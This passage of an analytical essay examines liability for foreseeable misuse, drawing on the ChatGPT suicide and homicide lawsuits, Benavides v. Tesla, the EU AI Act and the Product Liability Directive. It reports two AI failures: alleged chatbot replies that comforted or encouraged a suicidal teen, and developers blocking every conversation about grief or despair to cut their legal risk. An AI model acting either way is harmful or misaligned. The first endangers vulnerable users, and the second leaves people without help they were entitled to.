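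Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Public reports don't mention any ruling on the misuse defence.

A more basic dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. If a court agreed, the families could still pursue their negligence claims, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

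A federal court in Florida rejected a similar argument in 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. This was an early ruling on whether the case could proceed, and it doesn't bind the California court. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

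The distinction between design and expression may be hard to apply to *Raine*. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a sentence that comforts or encourages a user is expression, even if the developer's training made such sentences more likely.

#### Victims who never agreed to the terms

Blaming the user is less persuasive when the victim is someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. One state lawsuit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal lawsuit concerns his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal suit while the state suit continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

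Adams was not a party to her son's agreement with OpenAI. Even if he broke every term, she hadn't accepted any of them by living with him. OpenAI can still argue that his actions, rather than its product's design, caused her death.

OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The argument depends partly on what OpenAI could detect. Closer monitoring might let a developer prevent more harm, but could also make it harder for the developer to argue that it didn't know about a threat.

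Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. These cases depend less on how any one user behaved, because a state can challenge a misleading promise of safety without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

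### Benavides v. Tesla

Car cases have gone further. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

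McGee had crossed several limits. He was speeding and wasn't watching the road, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's automatic speed control. He was also using Autopilot on an ordinary road, although Tesla said in its manual that the steering function was intended for controlled-access highways. He testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon, argued that Tesla knew where Autopilot was meant to work but let drivers use it elsewhere, and that its marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Tesla said McGee was solely at fault and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

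On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable for a defective design and a failure to warn. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensatory damages for the whole crash | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | About $243 million |

Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, finding that Tesla was mostly repeating arguments she had already rejected.

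One verdict doesn't show how juries generally divide responsibility. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury found for Tesla in a suit by Justine Hsu, whose car had hit a kerb while she was using Autopilot on a city street. Tesla pointed out that its manual warned against this. The two cases differed in many ways, but it may have mattered that Hsu was a user who had received the warnings, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not.

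#### Where Autopilot should work

Almost two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add technical safeguards to keep systems like Autopilot from operating outside the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB, which later investigated the Uber crash, made the recommendation after investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida. A car can enforce such a limit by checking its location against a map of suitable highways, much as DJI's drones did with no-fly zones.

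Tesla held that such limits didn't apply to a system like Autopilot, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This is an argument for relying on rules alone. It has some merit, since the driver can see roadworks or fog that no map shows, and a restriction could block safe uses on good roads that the map leaves out. But the driver's ability to judge conditions like fog doesn't justify letting the system steer on a road that its maker already knows is unsuitable.

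The NTSB can't order carmakers to do anything, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can require recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more alerts and checks on drivers' attention, but it still didn't confine Autopilot to highways. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role. If drivers respond to the new alerts as they did to Tesla's earlier reminders, some will learn to satisfy the checks without paying much more attention.

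### European law

The EU deals with foreseeable misuse before an accident, through the AI Act, and afterwards, through product liability.

#### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, must assess the risks of both its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 9 requires them to eliminate or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. This order is similar to ISO's for machinery.

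Deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally, must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. People who use AI only for personal purposes aren't deployers.

The duties apply in stages. Bans on certain practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, on 2 August 2025. The act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would postpone these two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

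The act doesn't fully cover the cases in this dispute. It leaves most rules on cars to separate vehicle legislation, and an office chatbot that helps the accountant with a spreadsheet usually isn't high-risk. The act lets authorities fine companies that break it, but doesn't give injured people a right to damages.

#### The new Product Liability Directive

That right comes from national law, including the rules that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 under the new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles for Europe the question that OpenAI disputes in California. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model's weights may not be liable under it.

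Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the preamble includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the foreseeable behaviour of children. The preamble also states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. An injured person still has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

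The directive also treats users and bystanders differently. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the harm, but a third party's fault doesn't reduce the maker's liability. If the Key Largo crash had happened in Europe with a car sold under the new rules, and a court had found the car defective, the maker would owe the bystanders full compensation. It could then try to recover part of that from the driver.

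The accountant's colleagues would get little help from these rules if she leaked their salaries. The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not a loss of privacy by itself. They could instead bring a claim under data protection law, normally against the employer, which is responsible for protecting their data even if she broke its policy.

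### What liability encourages

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. In *Benavides*, Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot worked for every driver at once, but only McGee could have kept his eyes on the road, which is a good reason to make both pay something.

Holding makers liable encourages them to build in technical limits if they bear enough of the harm. Suppose a carmaker could prevent eight crashes a year, each doing $5 million of harm, by restricting its system to highways. The restriction would prevent $40 million of harm a year and cost the company $20 million in sales, so it is worth having. A company that pays for all the harm would adopt it, but one that pays for a third would save only about $13 million and would be better off without it.

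Punitive damages can make up the difference. Tesla's $243 million is nearly twice the compensatory damages for the whole crash. But punitive damages are unpredictable, and many victims settle or never sue.

Holding users liable gives them a reason to be careful, and it avoids making careful customers pay for careless ones through higher prices. It works badly when the user can't pay. McGee's share of the compensatory damages was about $86 million, and Florida doesn't generally make one wrongdoer cover another's share. He had settled separately with the plaintiffs, but hardly any driver has that much money or insurance. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. People who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little financial reason to prevent it, and their victims aren't fully compensated. Compulsory insurance helps with compensation, but only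 up to the policy's limit.

Holding makers liable can also lead them to restrict too much. A chatbot developer may have to pay for a harmful answer but seldom for a refusal that leaves somebody without help. A developer that blocks every conversation about grief or despair lowers its legal risk but may fail many people who would have benefited. Courts can limit this effect by asking, as the Restatement does, whether the alternative design would have been safer overall.

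Liability could also discourage developers from measuring how often users ignore limits. A developer that runs seeded tests and finds that one user in ten ignores a warning has created evidence that the misuse was foreseeable, so its lawyers might prefer that it never ran the tests. The word "reasonably" reduces this temptation, because a developer can be liable for misuse it should have foreseen even if it didn't look. Regulators could reduce it further by requiring the tests.
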